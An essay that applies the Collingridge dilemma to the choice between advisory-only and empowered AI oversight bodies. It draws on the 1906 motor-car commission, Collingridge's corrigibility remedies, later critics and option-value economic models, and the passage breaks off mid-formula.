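# The Collingridge dilemma as an argument for advisory-first AI institutions

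## The dilemma and the argument drawn from it

The Collingridge dilemma, or dilemma of control, is a problem about the timing of decisions on new technology. David Collingridge, then at Aston University, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change its course cheaply but know too little about its harms to know what to change. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (p. 19, cited in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Genus and Stirling complain that researchers cite the dilemma much more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, which proposed several ways out of it. One was corrigibility, which means choosing decisions whose errors people can find and correct quickly and cheaply.

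In AI policy, the dilemma bears on the design of public institutions. From 2023, Britain and the United States set up bodies that test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) but cannot order developers to do anything. One defence of this arrangement is that nobody yet understands the harms of AI well enough to write good law, so a government should create an advisory body now and decide about legal powers after the body has gathered evidence. This report calls that policy "advisory-first". Its critics start from the same dilemma and conclude that a body created without powers will still lack them when it needs them, and that the industry will by then be much stronger.

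Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, notes that Collingridge began from two conditions for avoiding a technology's unwanted effects. Somebody must know that the technology has or will have them, and somebody must be able to change it. Early on, the knowledge is missing (the information problem), and later the ability to change the technology is missing (the entrenchment problem), because other technologies, investments and habits have grown up around it and would have to change too. Croy then recasts the passage as a formal argument. A society can try to control a technology by predicting its consequences or by reacting to them. Prediction fails because it is unreliable and reaction fails because the technology has become rigid, so control fails either way.

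Croy objects that the two options leave out a middle period, where most technologies spend much of their lives. During this period, people can predict some consequences with some reliability and can still change some things. If this is right, it matters a good deal how long the period lasts and whether an institution can act within it.

### The motor car in 1906

According to Croy, Collingridge illustrated the dilemma with the motor car. In 1908, changing the car's design or use would have been easy, on Collingridge's account, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman gives a similar example in *From Ethics to Law* (2023). He writes that a British Royal Commission, which reported in July 1906, studied the risks of motor cars, and that the chief risk was thought to be the dust they threw up. Transport now produces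 about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions.

The documents of the time support only part of this. The commission's terms of reference, in The Gazette, begin with how the Motor Car Acts of 1896 and 1903 were working. The Spectator (1906) listed the principal recommendations in the week of publication: abolishing the general speed limit of twenty miles an hour, letting local authorities impose a limit of twelve in towns and at dangerous corners, punishing drunken drivers, and raising the taxes on cars. Dust is not on the list, though the tax money was to be spent on improving the roads. *No Speed Limit for Motor Cars*, an October 1906 article in the magazine *Progress*, treats the speed limit as the main feature of the report and puts dust under a separate heading.

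Dust did matter a great deal to the public. In their own submission, in Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905), motorists called it the chief cause of hostility to the car, and the commission found that dust caused material damage and discomfort to people living by the roads. Still, judging by these summaries, the commission's main subject was speed and dangerous driving. Chesterman's example still holds despite this correction, since none of these accounts mentions the climate. The commission treated exhaust as a nuisance, proposing to make it an offence to emit smoke or visible vapour so as to cause annoyance or danger.

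Resistance to controlling cars had already formed by 1908, the year Collingridge chose as his example of easy control, and decades before anyone worried about carbon dioxide. This doesn't fit neatly with the dilemma's division into early and late. Hansard (1908), the record of debates in Parliament, reports a House of Lords discussion on 29 July of that year. Lord Willoughby complained that two years had passed without legislation and that motorists had "every possible social and financial influence behind them". Lord Montagu, a keen motorist, warned that drastic legislation would hurt a large number of workers and a large amount of capital. The number of cars had risen from 51,000 to 88,600 in the sixteen months before May 1906.

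The government's spokesman answered with an early version of the case for waiting, arguing that delay might produce more general agreement and then a lasting law that would not need constant tinkering. Some of the commission's advice did become law. As Commercial Motor's *Royal conclusions* recounts, Lloyd George used his 1909 Budget to make motorists pay for the roads, through a graduated licence duty and a petrol tax of threepence a gallon. But the speed limit shows that an early rule can become entrenched just as a technology can. Police in 46 of 88 counties did not use the speed limit section of the Act at all, and the commission wanted it gone, yet Parliament kept it until the Road Traffic Act of 1930.

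### From advice to control

The choice facing a government is wider than "regulate" or "wait". A public body can have more or less authority over an industry, and it helps to separate five steps:

1. Study and advise. The body collects evidence, publishes it and makes recommendations. The commission of 1906 stopped here.
2. Test by consent. Developers let the body examine their products, on terms that they are free to refuse.
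3. Compel information. The law obliges developers to give access to their systems, disclose documents or report incidents.
4. Set binding rules, with penalties for those who break them.
5. Stop an activity. The body can delay a product, restrict its use or forbid it.

An advisory body works within the first two steps. Authority to compel information is an information power. Authority to set binding rules or stop an activity is a coercive power. "Conversion" means the move from advice to coercive powers, whether the advisory body receives them or legislators create a regulator based on its work. Governments need not take these steps in order. Britain imposed a speed limit on cars and required them to carry number plates before it appointed the commission to study them.

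The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is on the second step. It is not a regulator, and it tests models by agreement with their developers. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) point out in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that Britain chose to monitor the risks of frontier AI but not to regulate its development. The government that took office in 2024 promised to fill this gap but had not done so by July 2025. The American counterpart is a testing centre in the Commerce Department now called CAISSI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It also began on the second step, signing voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 under its first name. Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect* that both countries had renamed their institutes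 within two years of the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023. Renaming an institute does not move it up a step, and the later record of both is a better guide to what voluntary testing can achieve.

### The case for advice first

The advisory-first argument rests on four premises:

1. Nobody yet understands the harms of AI well enough to say what the law should forbid.
2. Rules written in that state of ignorance are likely to be wrong, and wrong rules are costly.
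3. A public body can learn what it needs to know without legal powers.
4. Legislators can add powers in time, once the evidence calls for them.

The argument needs all four premises. Ignorance and the harm bad rules can do are reasons to wait before making rules, but waiting does little good unless somebody learns something in the meantime, and the learning is wasted if the institution gets its powers too late.

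The clearest example of this reasoning is in British policy. Ritchie and colleagues find it as early as October 2016, when a House of Commons committee worried about bias in AI systems but judged that further study should come before regulation. In 2017 the Royal Society considered overarching rules inappropriate but accepted that particular uses might merit restriction. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered existing regulation sufficient and proposed a voluntary code. In a July 2022 policy paper, the government asked regulators to focus on high risks rather than hypothetical ones and to prefer guidance to new burdens.

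The white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, turned this habit into a plan. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply, including safety, fairness and transparency, but initially without statutory force, on the grounds that legislating too early could burden firms and make it harder for the government to adapt as the technology changed. The government expected to add a legal duty on regulators to have regard to the principles after an initial period. This is the fourth premise in practice, although the proposed duty was light and fell on regulators, not developers.

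Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, applied the argument to frontier AI in a speech on 26 October 2023. He said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood. He also announced the AI Safety Institute, saying that companies should not be left to judge the safety of their own models and that the leading developers had already given Britain privileged access to them. These claims make up most of the advisory-first position, which holds that the harms are uncertain, early law would be a mistake, and a public body can find out what it needs to by agreement with companies. Sunak said much less about how, or how fast, powers would follow.

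Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, made a related case the same year in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*. He favours "soft law", meaning technical standards, codes of conduct, official guidance and other non-binding norms for firms. He argues that legislation moves more slowly than software, so detailed rules go out of date, and that requiring permission in advance keeps useful products from the public. He adds that courts and consumer-protection agencies can already deal with much of the real harm that occurs. Thierer strongly supports the first two premises but has less need of the fourth, because he sees soft law as a lasting way to govern a fast-moving technology rather than a stage before a regulator is set up. An advisory body that he would welcome might therefore disappoint someone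 who accepted it expecting a regulator to follow.

To show that early rules can do harm, Chesterman cites the American restriction on stem-cell research in 2001, after which researchers in the United States fell behind those abroad. The example shows that a restriction can move research elsewhere, but it is weak evidence that ignorance of harm leads to bad rules, because the restriction came from a moral objection to the research. The British speed limit is a better example. Parliament guessed at the number, the police in half the country ignored the limit, and an official inquiry failed to get it removed.

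### The counter-argument

The reply to all this takes the same form:

1. Evidence of a technology's harms arrives together with its entrenchment, because widespread use produces both.
2. The interests that have grown up around the technology then resist control.
3. An adviser cannot act on what it has learned. It can only ask others to act.

If these premises hold, a government that waits for clear evidence before it grants powers will grant them only after the technology has become hard to control, so the powers should exist before the evidence is complete.

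Recent writing on AI relies heavily on the idea that evidence of a technology's risks emerges through its use. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites scholars who find that many risks of generative AI become apparent only after firms have deployed the systems widely. It also discusses the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. Thierer uses this gap in speed to argue for soft law, while critics use it to argue that legal institutions should start early. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) says that in critical infrastructure and other high-stakes sectors, people may recognise AI's consequences only after significant harm has occurred.

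This link is strong for some harms and weak for others. Nobody could have measured the car's effect on the climate with one car, or with a thousand. But before the public uses a model, a tester can examine whether it will help a novice make a weapon. Pre-release testing is an attempt to get evidence before a technology becomes entrenched, and where it works, the critics' first premise fails. It is much less useful for harms that come from millions of people using a system for years.

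The interests that resist control can grow quickly. In *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, published in Just Security, Chesterman writes that private investment in AI in 2022 was eighteen times that of 2013, and that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked that year. In his 2026 essay, he observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose any specific proposal in practice. This suggests that adding powers to an advisory institution becomes harder while it is still studying the technology. It does not prove that control becomes impossible, since rich industries do end up under regulation.

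Lord Willoughby described the weakness of advice in 1908. Some local authorities had put up notices outside villages asking motorists to slow down. He predicted that, without a penalty, drivers would soon get used to the notices and ignore them.

Governments have mostly sided with the advocates of waiting. Chesterman writes in *When to Regulate AI* that the real question about an emerging technology is almost always when to regulate it, rather than whether to. In the Just Security article, he says that most states focus on the first half of the dilemma, predicting and averting harms, for instance by setting up research institutes to evaluate risks. They fear overregulating more than underregulating, because strict rules might drive innovation elsewhere. He thinks this is rational for small countries, which have to accept the rules that larger ones make. But an institute that only evaluates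 risks addresses the information problem without addressing the entrenchment problem.

Whether powers can come in time depends on how long control stays feasible. The lead time is the period from the first official proposal of a power to the day a government can enforce it. Suppose a body needs two years to gather convincing evidence and the lead time is three years. That five-year delay is tolerable if control stays feasible for thirty years, but if it stays feasible for only four, the powers arrive a year too late, even though the body did its work well and Parliament acted at its usual pace. The four-year case is the relevant one for people with short timelines, who believe that AI able to do most of the work of AI research, or of skilled people generally, is only a few years away. Fast progress would shorten the period in which control is feasible but not the time it takes to pass a bill.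 It would also make detailed rules go out of date sooner, so short timelines lend some support to the premise that early rules will be wrong, while undermining the premise that powers can wait.

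## What Collingridge himself recommended

Both sides rely on a sentence from page 19 of *The Social Control of Technology*, but Collingridge spent much of the rest of the book looking for ways around the problem that sentence describes. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, even count him among the dilemma's critics. He stopped active research in the early 1990s, long before anyone proposed an AI institute, so his books can't show which side he would have taken, though they do show whether his reasoning leads to advisory-first institutions.

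### Deciding under ignorance

Collingridge began from the distinction in decision theory between deciding under risk and deciding under ignorance. Someone who decides under risk can list the possible outcomes of each option and give each outcome a probability. The usual rule is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and take the option with the highest total. Someone who decides under ignorance can't do this, because they don't know all the possible outcomes.

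A planner in 1908 could have drawn up such a list for the motor car, with dust, collisions and speeding on it. More research would have improved the probability estimates for those items, but it wouldn't have added lead in petrol to the list. Croy reports that Collingridge put decisions about new technologies in this second class. He therefore rejected Bayesian decision theory, which works with probabilities, as a way out of the dilemma. Liebert and Schmidt note he thought that nobody could foresee a technology's development in any detail, because too many unknown factors affect it.

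People can be wrong about a technology's uses as well as its side effects. In *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, Sollie gives the example of Alexander Graham Bell, who designed the telephone for commerce and could not imagine that people would use it privately. An official study based on Bell's description would have covered only commercial use. Sollie adds that people may know a technology's consequences and still disagree about how to weigh them. An institute can't settle such disagreements by running more tests.

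Collingridge took his alternative from Karl Popper, who held that scientists can never prove a theory but can expose it to tests that might refute it. Collingridge's 1979 thesis, *The fallibilist theory of value and its application to decision making*, applies this idea to choices. A decision is rational if the people making it submit it to criticism, whether or not it maximises anything. Any decision may turn out to be wrong, so Collingridge favoured decisions that people can easily reverse.

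The opposing view, which he called "justificationist", treats a decision as rational only if somebody can fully justify it. Collingridge's theory of decisions rejects that requirement, although a reader could take his famous sentence to mean that a government must meet it before acting. The sentence says that early on, too little is known about a technology's harms "to warrant controlling its development". A government that withholds powers until the evidence fully justifies them is applying the standard he argued against. His theory doesn't favour regulation either, since a decision to regulate may also be wrong. The test for both decisions is how soon anyone would find the mistake and what it would take to undo it.

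### His remedies

Collingridge had given up on forecasting, so he worked on the entrenchment problem, looking for ways to keep technologies controllable after they matured. Genus and Stirling list several remedies that he regarded as equivalent.

Collingridge's best-known recommendation is to make corrigible decisions. The cost of a mistake depends on how much people spend watching for it, how much damage it does before they correct it, how long the correction takes, and how much the remedy costs, which Collingridge called the control cost. Where nobody can estimate the control cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because people lose less when they abandon them.

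Collingridge distinguished corrigibility from controllability, which is society's ability to change the direction of a technology in good time and without too much difficulty or expense. If staff at an AI testing body find a flaw in a model and the developer agrees to fix it, they have helped to correct one error but haven't gained any ability to change what the industry builds.

Keeping options open means developing several technologies side by side, so that a society doesn't depend on any single one. Collingridge called time a "powerful closer of options". Croy objects that counting options is pointless, because every decision closes some and opens others. People instead need a supply of desirable options, which they can't recognise without some ability to predict.

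A related remedy is to choose technologies that are insensitive to error. With these, people can discover and fix a mistake quickly, and the wrong choice costs little more than the right one would have. Because mistakes matter less, people can tolerate ignorance.

Entrenchment also needs managing. Liebert and Schmidt compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track. Competition makes it even harder to change direction, because firms or countries that race to perfect one kind of technology stop exploring alternatives and become less critical of the one they have. Collingridge wanted public scrutiny to continue after a technology had become entrenched, and accepted that it might sometimes lead people to reverse deep commitments. He would therefore have wanted a body that studies AI to keep studying it, but also somebody able to act on its findings.

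### Power stations and the hedging circle

Electricity planning, one of Collingridge's cases, shows how several of these problems combine. He described a "hedging circle", in which planners build spare capacity in case demand grows, and that capacity then helps to produce the demand.

Suppose a country's peak demand is 50 gigawatts, and forecasts for ten years ahead range from 55 to 80. The only kind of power station available takes ten years to build. The planners consider a shortage the worst possible error, so they order enough stations to meet a demand of 80. When the stations open, there is plenty of electricity to sell. Consumers adjust, perhaps by installing electric heating, and demand reaches 75. The planners conclude that the high forecast was nearly right and use the same method again.

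The planners cannot know whether demand would have reached 75 without the new stations, so in Popper's terms they have protected the forecast from refutation. The decision fails Collingridge's test at the first step, because nobody discovers the mistake. Energy efficiency and small local generators might have met people's needs, but both look risky to a planner who counts only shortages as errors. Genus and Stirling think later experience has exposed the fallacy.

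The ten-year construction time causes much of the harm. It forces planners to commit themselves when they know least, and if demand falls short, they find out after they have spent most of the money. Any replacement takes another ten years. If a station took two years to build, the planners could wait until the eighth year, when the forecasts might range only from 58 to 62. They would still be ignorant of much, but any error in their forecast would be small.

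Collingridge generalised this into an argument about scale. He treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as signs of an inflexible technology. He applied these criteria to system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. Large units may be cheaper if the plan is right, but they are slow and expensive to change if it is wrong. A system of many small units loses some economies of scale but is easier to change.

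The same reasoning applies to legislation, which also has a lead time. Legislators who want a power to be ready in three years may have to vote for it on today's evidence, just as the planners had to order their stations. Advisory-first is therefore a corrigible policy only if legislators can quickly give the advisory body powers. Otherwise, creating a body without powers has the defect that Collingridge found in large power stations, because people can notice the mistake long before they can correct it.

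### What experts can settle

Collingridge thought experts were part of the problem. In his later work he described them as unduly optimistic, too technical, and inclined to serve the large organisations and governments that commissioned their work. Genus and Stirling list three reasons he gave for expert bias going undetected. Some interests can afford much more expertise than others. A few people may dominate a field, as Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, did when his findings set a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Secrecy rules also shield important facts from criticism. An institute that can examine models only on terms the developers accept is exposed to at least the imbalance in expertise and the secrecy.

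Collingridge and Colin Reeve took the argument further in *Science Speaks to Power* (1986), with two models of what happens when scientific findings enter a policy debate. In the over-critical model, the parties want different policies and much depends on the outcome. Each side searches the other's evidence for faults, so findings that specialists would normally accept never become settled, and more research gives the parties more to argue about. In the under-critical model, the parties already agree on a policy. They accept supporting evidence with little scrutiny, and it lends authority to their choice. The evidence doesn't decide the policy in either case.

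Kehoe's limit for lead looks like a product of under-criticism. An issue may also pass from one state to the other when a consensus breaks down. In *Science speaks to Power*, an online diagram based on the book, McDonnell suggests joining the two models into a single loop. The number of such issues had grown since the war. In *The Limits of Science for Policy*, a short magazine essay, Collingridge pointed to the chemical industry, whose success had made it necessary to control many hundreds of substances.

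If the two models are right, a body that can only give advice is in a weak position. Advisory-first assumes that legislators will add powers once the evidence justifies them. With over-criticism, the evidence never clearly justifies new powers, because firms that stand to lose money can pay experts to contest it. With under-criticism, a government that has already chosen light regulation will accept reassuring test results too easily. The models can't explain every case, though, since some advice does become law, as the motor car commission's proposals for higher taxes did.

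An adviser may also be tempted to sound more certain than it is. Project Syndicate's 2011 article *risky advice* describes policymakers' preference for a single "definitive" expert view. Experts respond by understating uncertainty and treating what they don't know as measurable risk. Collingridge warned against confusing ignorance with risk in this way, and a body that can only persuade has a strong motive to do so.

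Collingridge expected experts to disagree. He saw nothing wrong with scientists acting as advocates, and he thought an appeal to shared background values might sometimes bring them together. On this view, an advisory body should publish its disagreements along with its conclusions. He also wanted power to be shared, and wrote in 1992 that learning by trial and error requires coordination between interest groups, "each having a veto". An advisory body cannot veto anything on anyone's behalf. His proposal has its own difficulty, because if the industry is one of the groups, it can veto the correction.

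### Later critics

Liebert and Schmidt say the dilemma rests on three assumptions. The first is that a technology's life divides into an early and a late stage, though Collingridge was never very specific about where either begins. The second is that knowledge, for this purpose, means predicting facts. The third is that the people who control a technology act on it from outside, much as an engineer adjusts a machine. Liebert and Schmidt reply that much modern research has practical purposes from the beginning. People can therefore debate those purposes while research programmes are being planned, even if they can't predict the results, and researchers can change a technology from inside. This adds options beyond an adviser or a regulator, but it helps less where private companies set the research agenda.

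They also warn that taking Collingridge's criteria seriously might lead people to stop developing new technologies altogether. Croy makes the related complaint that flexibility is expensive. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated what it would cost to monitor air pollution, or what the pollution itself would cost. A developer can't spend everything on catching errors, and needs some idea of how serious they are likely to be to decide how much to spend. When a problem is urgent, as in the search for an AIDS treatment, a less flexible approach may be the reasonable one.

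Collingridge answered that people can judge a system's flexibility by looking at the system alone, without knowing how it will interact with the world. That seems right, since anyone can see that a ten-year power station is harder to change than a two-year one. But this only ranks the options, and Croy is right that it can't show how much the extra flexibility is worth.

In their review of "responsible innovation", Genus and Stirling cite ten works that invoke the dilemma and three that go on to discuss corrigibility, as examples rather than a systematic count. They find that writers in the field cite Collingridge mainly on the information problem and often reduce his advice to monitoring and searching for errors. The argument for advisory-first institutions involves the same partial reading.

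They also criticise Collingridge. He favoured small steps and wrote that people ought to avoid decisions they can't take incrementally, which is hard to reconcile with problems such as climate change that call for large, urgent action. He also paid little attention to institutions, and never explained who counts as affected by a technology or how those people could gain influence over it. Neither side in the argument about AI bodies can therefore take a ready-made institutional design from his work.

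### Knowledge and control as separate conditions

Collingridge described knowledge and control as moving in opposite directions over time. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that either can be strong or weak at any stage of a technology's life. Knowledge conditions concern what people understand about a risk, its causes and the likely effect of intervening. Control conditions include technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support.

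This explains some cases that the dilemma doesn't. A new technology may carry familiar risks, as when a disruptive new factory emits pollutants that chemists already understand. Parson thinks most environmental successes of the past forty years were of this kind. Advocates of control often lost early disputes, but as the activity grew, it became easier to show that the harm was serious and that remedies were affordable. For example, regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the roads and then began to clean them up. This history is probably the best support for the view that powers can follow evidence. But Parson adds the condition that nature must be able to withstand the harm in the meantime without sudden collapse or irreversible damage.

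According to Parson, Collingridge thought nuclear power showed the dilemma most strongly. Parson responds by citing its safety record. He puts projected public deaths from radiation at zero for Three Mile Island and about zero for Fukushima, though the Fukushima evacuation caused roughly fifty deaths. For Chernobyl, he cites about 35 early deaths and a projected 4,000 from cancer. By comparison, he attributes 13,200 deaths in 2010 to coal-fired power in the United States. Nobody could predict severe reactor accidents well, because they are rare and have complicated causes. But there were few plants, competent organisations ran most of them, engineers could build in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposed strict control in principle.

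So regulators held strong powers over a technology whose worst failures they didn't fully understand, and Parson thinks this went fairly well. He admits that a few decades may be too short to judge, and that the controls may have been excessive. If strict controls kept utilities burning coal, then by his own figures overcaution could have caused a great many deaths.

He classes artificial intelligence among "weakly defined" technologies, which are harder to regulate because one name covers many activities with different risks. A law that regulates such a technology by name may cover too much or too little, and developers may escape it through small technical changes, as researchers did with clumsy attempts to ban cloning. This is a better argument for advisory-first institutions than general ignorance is, because legislators will struggle to draft a power if they can't say what it covers.

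Parson nevertheless draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks that where waiting could cause serious harm, governments should adopt controls before they know exactly what terms they want, and delegate more authority to expert agencies that can tighten, loosen or redirect those controls. He also wants risk assessors to take disciplined speculation seriously, which an advisory body could do well. He acknowledges drawbacks, including weaker accountability and a shift of authority from elected bodies to technocrats.

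Parson gives another reason not to treat uncertainty as neutral grounds for delay. He cites Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argue that when a fishery's sustainable catch is uncertain, political pressure pushes officials towards optimistic estimates, so people overfish even where laws exist to prevent it. Neither legal powers nor a period set aside for study removes this pressure.

### Holding a power and using it

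Ignorance of a technology's harms is a good reason not to fix detailed rules. The case for advisory-first institutions depends on a different claim, that such ignorance is a reason for an institution not to hold powers at all. But an institution can hold legal authority to act without issuing an order or a rule, and most of the detailed knowledge is needed when it issues one.

Suppose that a law lets an agency delay the release of an AI model for sixty days if tests give it reasonable grounds to expect serious harm. The legislators must decide which developers the law covers, what counts as reasonable grounds and how a developer can appeal, but they don't need to know what the harm will be. These decisions still take a good deal of knowledge, but much less than writing technical limits into the statute would. The 20-mile-an-hour speed limit shows the risk of writing such limits into law.

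There is some precedent for restricting an activity because its dangers are unknown. When biologists began to recombine DNA in the early 1970s, the research stopped under a moratorium while experts assessed the risk, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. Parson stresses how favourable the conditions were, with strong public influence over research funding and a small, closely connected group of scientists. A government can't count on the same influence over the leading AI companies.

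By Collingridge's test, a narrow power is more corrigible than either a detailed rule or no power. If a government withholds powers and this proves to be a mistake, the mistake becomes clear when harm appears, and correcting it takes as long as passing a law. If it grants a power that turns out to be unnecessary, the agency can leave it unused. If it sets a detailed rule that is wrong, the mistake may stay hidden, because nobody sees the products that firms decided not to build.

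The best reply is that regulators become entrenched too. Agencies acquire staff and budgets, and firms design their products around the requirements. Large companies may come to like a rule that their smaller rivals can't afford. Repealing a rule takes legislative time, just as passing it does, and the speed limit stayed in force long after the official advice to abolish it. Even an unused power has effects. Investors may avoid a product that an agency could stop on vague grounds, and after an accident the public may demand that the agency use its power before anyone knows what went wrong. A single national regulator with a broad licensing system would be much like the large, inflexible projects that Collingridge distrusted.

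This reply is strong against detailed rules and broad licensing but weaker against a narrow power to delay, especially one that expires unless legislators renew it or takes effect only when a condition set in statute is met. It also counts against advisory bodies. A body that tests by consent comes to depend on good relations with developers, and developers plan on keeping their freedom to refuse, so both may resist a later move to binding powers.

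Deciding the matter with Collingridge's theory therefore still requires some prediction. The value of keeping the choice open depends on how fast the industry becomes entrenched compared with how fast a government can grant a power or take one away. Those speeds are easier to estimate than the harms of a technology nobody has used yet, and his argument from ignorance gives no reason to stop trying.

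## Formal models of waiting to learn

Economists have studied a simpler version of this choice since 1974, in which someone has two options, can't undo one of them, and expects to know more later. Their models leave out most of the politics of regulation, but they give exact conditions under which waiting is better, so we can check whether an advisory-first policy meets them.

### Option value

Option value is what a person gains by keeping a choice open until more is known. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea in environmental economics. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) later restated the simplest case, in which a planner can develop or preserve a piece of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and the planner learns what the land will be worth in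 the second period only when that period begins.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developing the land now earns 2 in the first period and 10 in the second. Wild land earns nothing in the first period and is worth either 0 or 18 in the second, with equal chances. A planner who considers only the average values the wild land at 9, so he expects to develop it in the second period anyway, for 10. Developing now earns 12 in total, so he builds at once. But he has overlooked that he will learn the wild land's value before he decides again. If it is worth 18, he can keep it, and if it is worth nothing, he can develop it and earn 10. Preserving the land for now is therefore worth 14 on average, compared with 12 for developing it at once.

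The option value in this example is 4, the difference between 14 and the 10 that the planner expected from preserving the land when he ignored what he would learn. Write W for the second-period value of the wild land and D for its value if developed. Fisher's formula is then:

option value = E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D])

E stands for the average over what might turn out to be true. In the first term, the planner learns and then picks the better use. In the second, he picks a use before learning and can't change it. The difference is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the planner disliking risk, but it can be too small to justify waiting. If building at once earned 5 in the first period instead of 2, the total would be 15, and the planner should build at once.

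Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion in the same year by considering a plan to run a ring road around Paris through public forests. Planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Fisher also showed that the idea is close to Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's theory of business investment, in which a firm can build a factory now or wait to see which way prices move. Fisher treated the option values in the two theories as equivalent, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates them. Arrow and Fisher's version measures the value of learning, given that the land is still wild, while Dixit and Pindyck's measures the net value of preserving it. In the example above, the value of learning is 4 and the net value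 of preserving the land is 2, because the planner gives up the early earnings in order to learn.

Waiting has option value only if there is an opportunity to gather new information, which the OECD lists as a necessary element alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Calculating that value also requires knowing the possible outcomes and their probabilities, which nobody does when deciding under ignorance in Collingridge's sense. So the models support his preference for flexible choices only for dangers that somebody can already name.

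### Regulation can be hard to reverse too

Critics and defenders of advisory-first policy can both draw on the land model, using the same mathematics. Critics can apply it to deployment and argue that a government should hold back a technology until more is known, because an entrenched technology is hard to withdraw. Defenders can apply it to legislation, since rules become entrenched too, and argue that the government should hold back the law.

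Economists found the same symmetry in environmental policy. The OECD concludes that policy costs, like environmental damage, may be irreversible, and gives the example of dedicated investment, which is spending on equipment that can't be converted to another use. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) cites Charles Kolstad's climate model, in which a society that has started to control emissions can't relax the controls later. That assumption is enough to make early precaution a mistake in his model.

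The choice therefore depends on which commitment is harder to undo, and that varies by case. A licensing system that an industry has spent ten years adapting to is much harder to repeal than a duty to report incidents. Similarly, a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose files the public has downloaded.

Unlike an advisory body, the planner controls the land in both periods, so it stays wild while he waits. An advisory body that studies AI doesn't stop anyone from deploying it in the meantime. It is more like a planner who surveys the land while builders work on it, and who must ask Parliament for authority to stop them when the survey is finished. If the authority comes too late, the land will already be built over and the survey can't help preserve it.

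### When expected learning calls for more caution now

Irreversibility favours caution in the land model, but many technologies also do damage that accumulates with use. Gollier and colleagues studied this case to test the "precautionary principle", the rule in some treaties that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious harm. They asked whether people who expect to learn more should consume less of a possibly toxic good today than people who expect to learn nothing.

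The model has two periods. People consume c₁ in the first and c₂ in the second. A fraction d of the first amount remains toxic, so total exposure in the second period is dc₁ + c₂. Each unit of exposure does damage x, which nobody knows at first. Before the second period, researchers produce evidence about x, and people use it to choose c₂.

The prospect of evidence has two opposite effects on decisions in the first period. Because people can adjust later, they expect to be better off and have less reason to worry now. Gollier and colleagues call this strategy "learn then act". But responding to what they learn also makes people's later exposure more variable, which is a reason to hold something in reserve, or "act then learn".

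Two features of people's preferences determine which effect is larger. Let v be the satisfaction people get from consumption in the second period. Risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much they dislike uncertainty. Prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how much more they save when the future becomes riskier. In the main cases that Gollier and colleagues solved, better information reduces consumption in the first period if and only if P ≥ 2A. In the standard case of constant relative risk aversion γ, A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, where c is consumption, so the condition becomes γ ≤ 1.

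In the paper's numerical example, damage is equally likely to be high or low, and γ is 0.5. The best level of consumption in the first period is 10 if no evidence is coming, and 4 if evidence will move the odds to 70–30 one way or the other. It is below 2 if people also can't reduce the stock of the toxic substance faster than it decays. When γ is 2, better evidence instead raises first-period consumption if there is no such limit, and can raise or lower it if there is.

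Published estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, so economists can't say which case applies. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that irreversibility favours caution more widely than economists had recognised, though the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. A politician who says "we will know more soon" is therefore relying on an unstated assumption, whether they conclude that we should wait or that we should act. The result concerns only how the prospect of evidence changes the right amount of precaution, and that amount may be large in both cases if the danger is great enough.

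### Adopting a technology gradually

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to technologies such as generative AI, and let society choose both whether and how widely to use one. In their model, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology has a probability μ of leading to a disaster, meaning it turns out to have many harmful uses. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate λ per year. When it does, each sector that has switched has a probability η of being unable to switch back. Damage in each sector is proportional to the technology's quality, since a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

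People learn in this model only by watching. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, and μ falls according to Bayes' rule at the rate λμ(1 − μ). Let N and O be the quality of the new and old technologies, g and h their growth rates, r the rate at which society discounts the future, α how well the new technology suits a sector and δ the damage it would do there. When damage would be large (δ at least α), a sector should switch once

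αN − O > μλη × [O/(r − h) + (δ − α)N/(r − g)].

The left side is the extra output from switching today. On the right, μλη is the chance that a disaster arrives now and traps the sector. The sector would then lose the amount in the bracket, which is all the future output of the old technology plus all the net damage from the new one.

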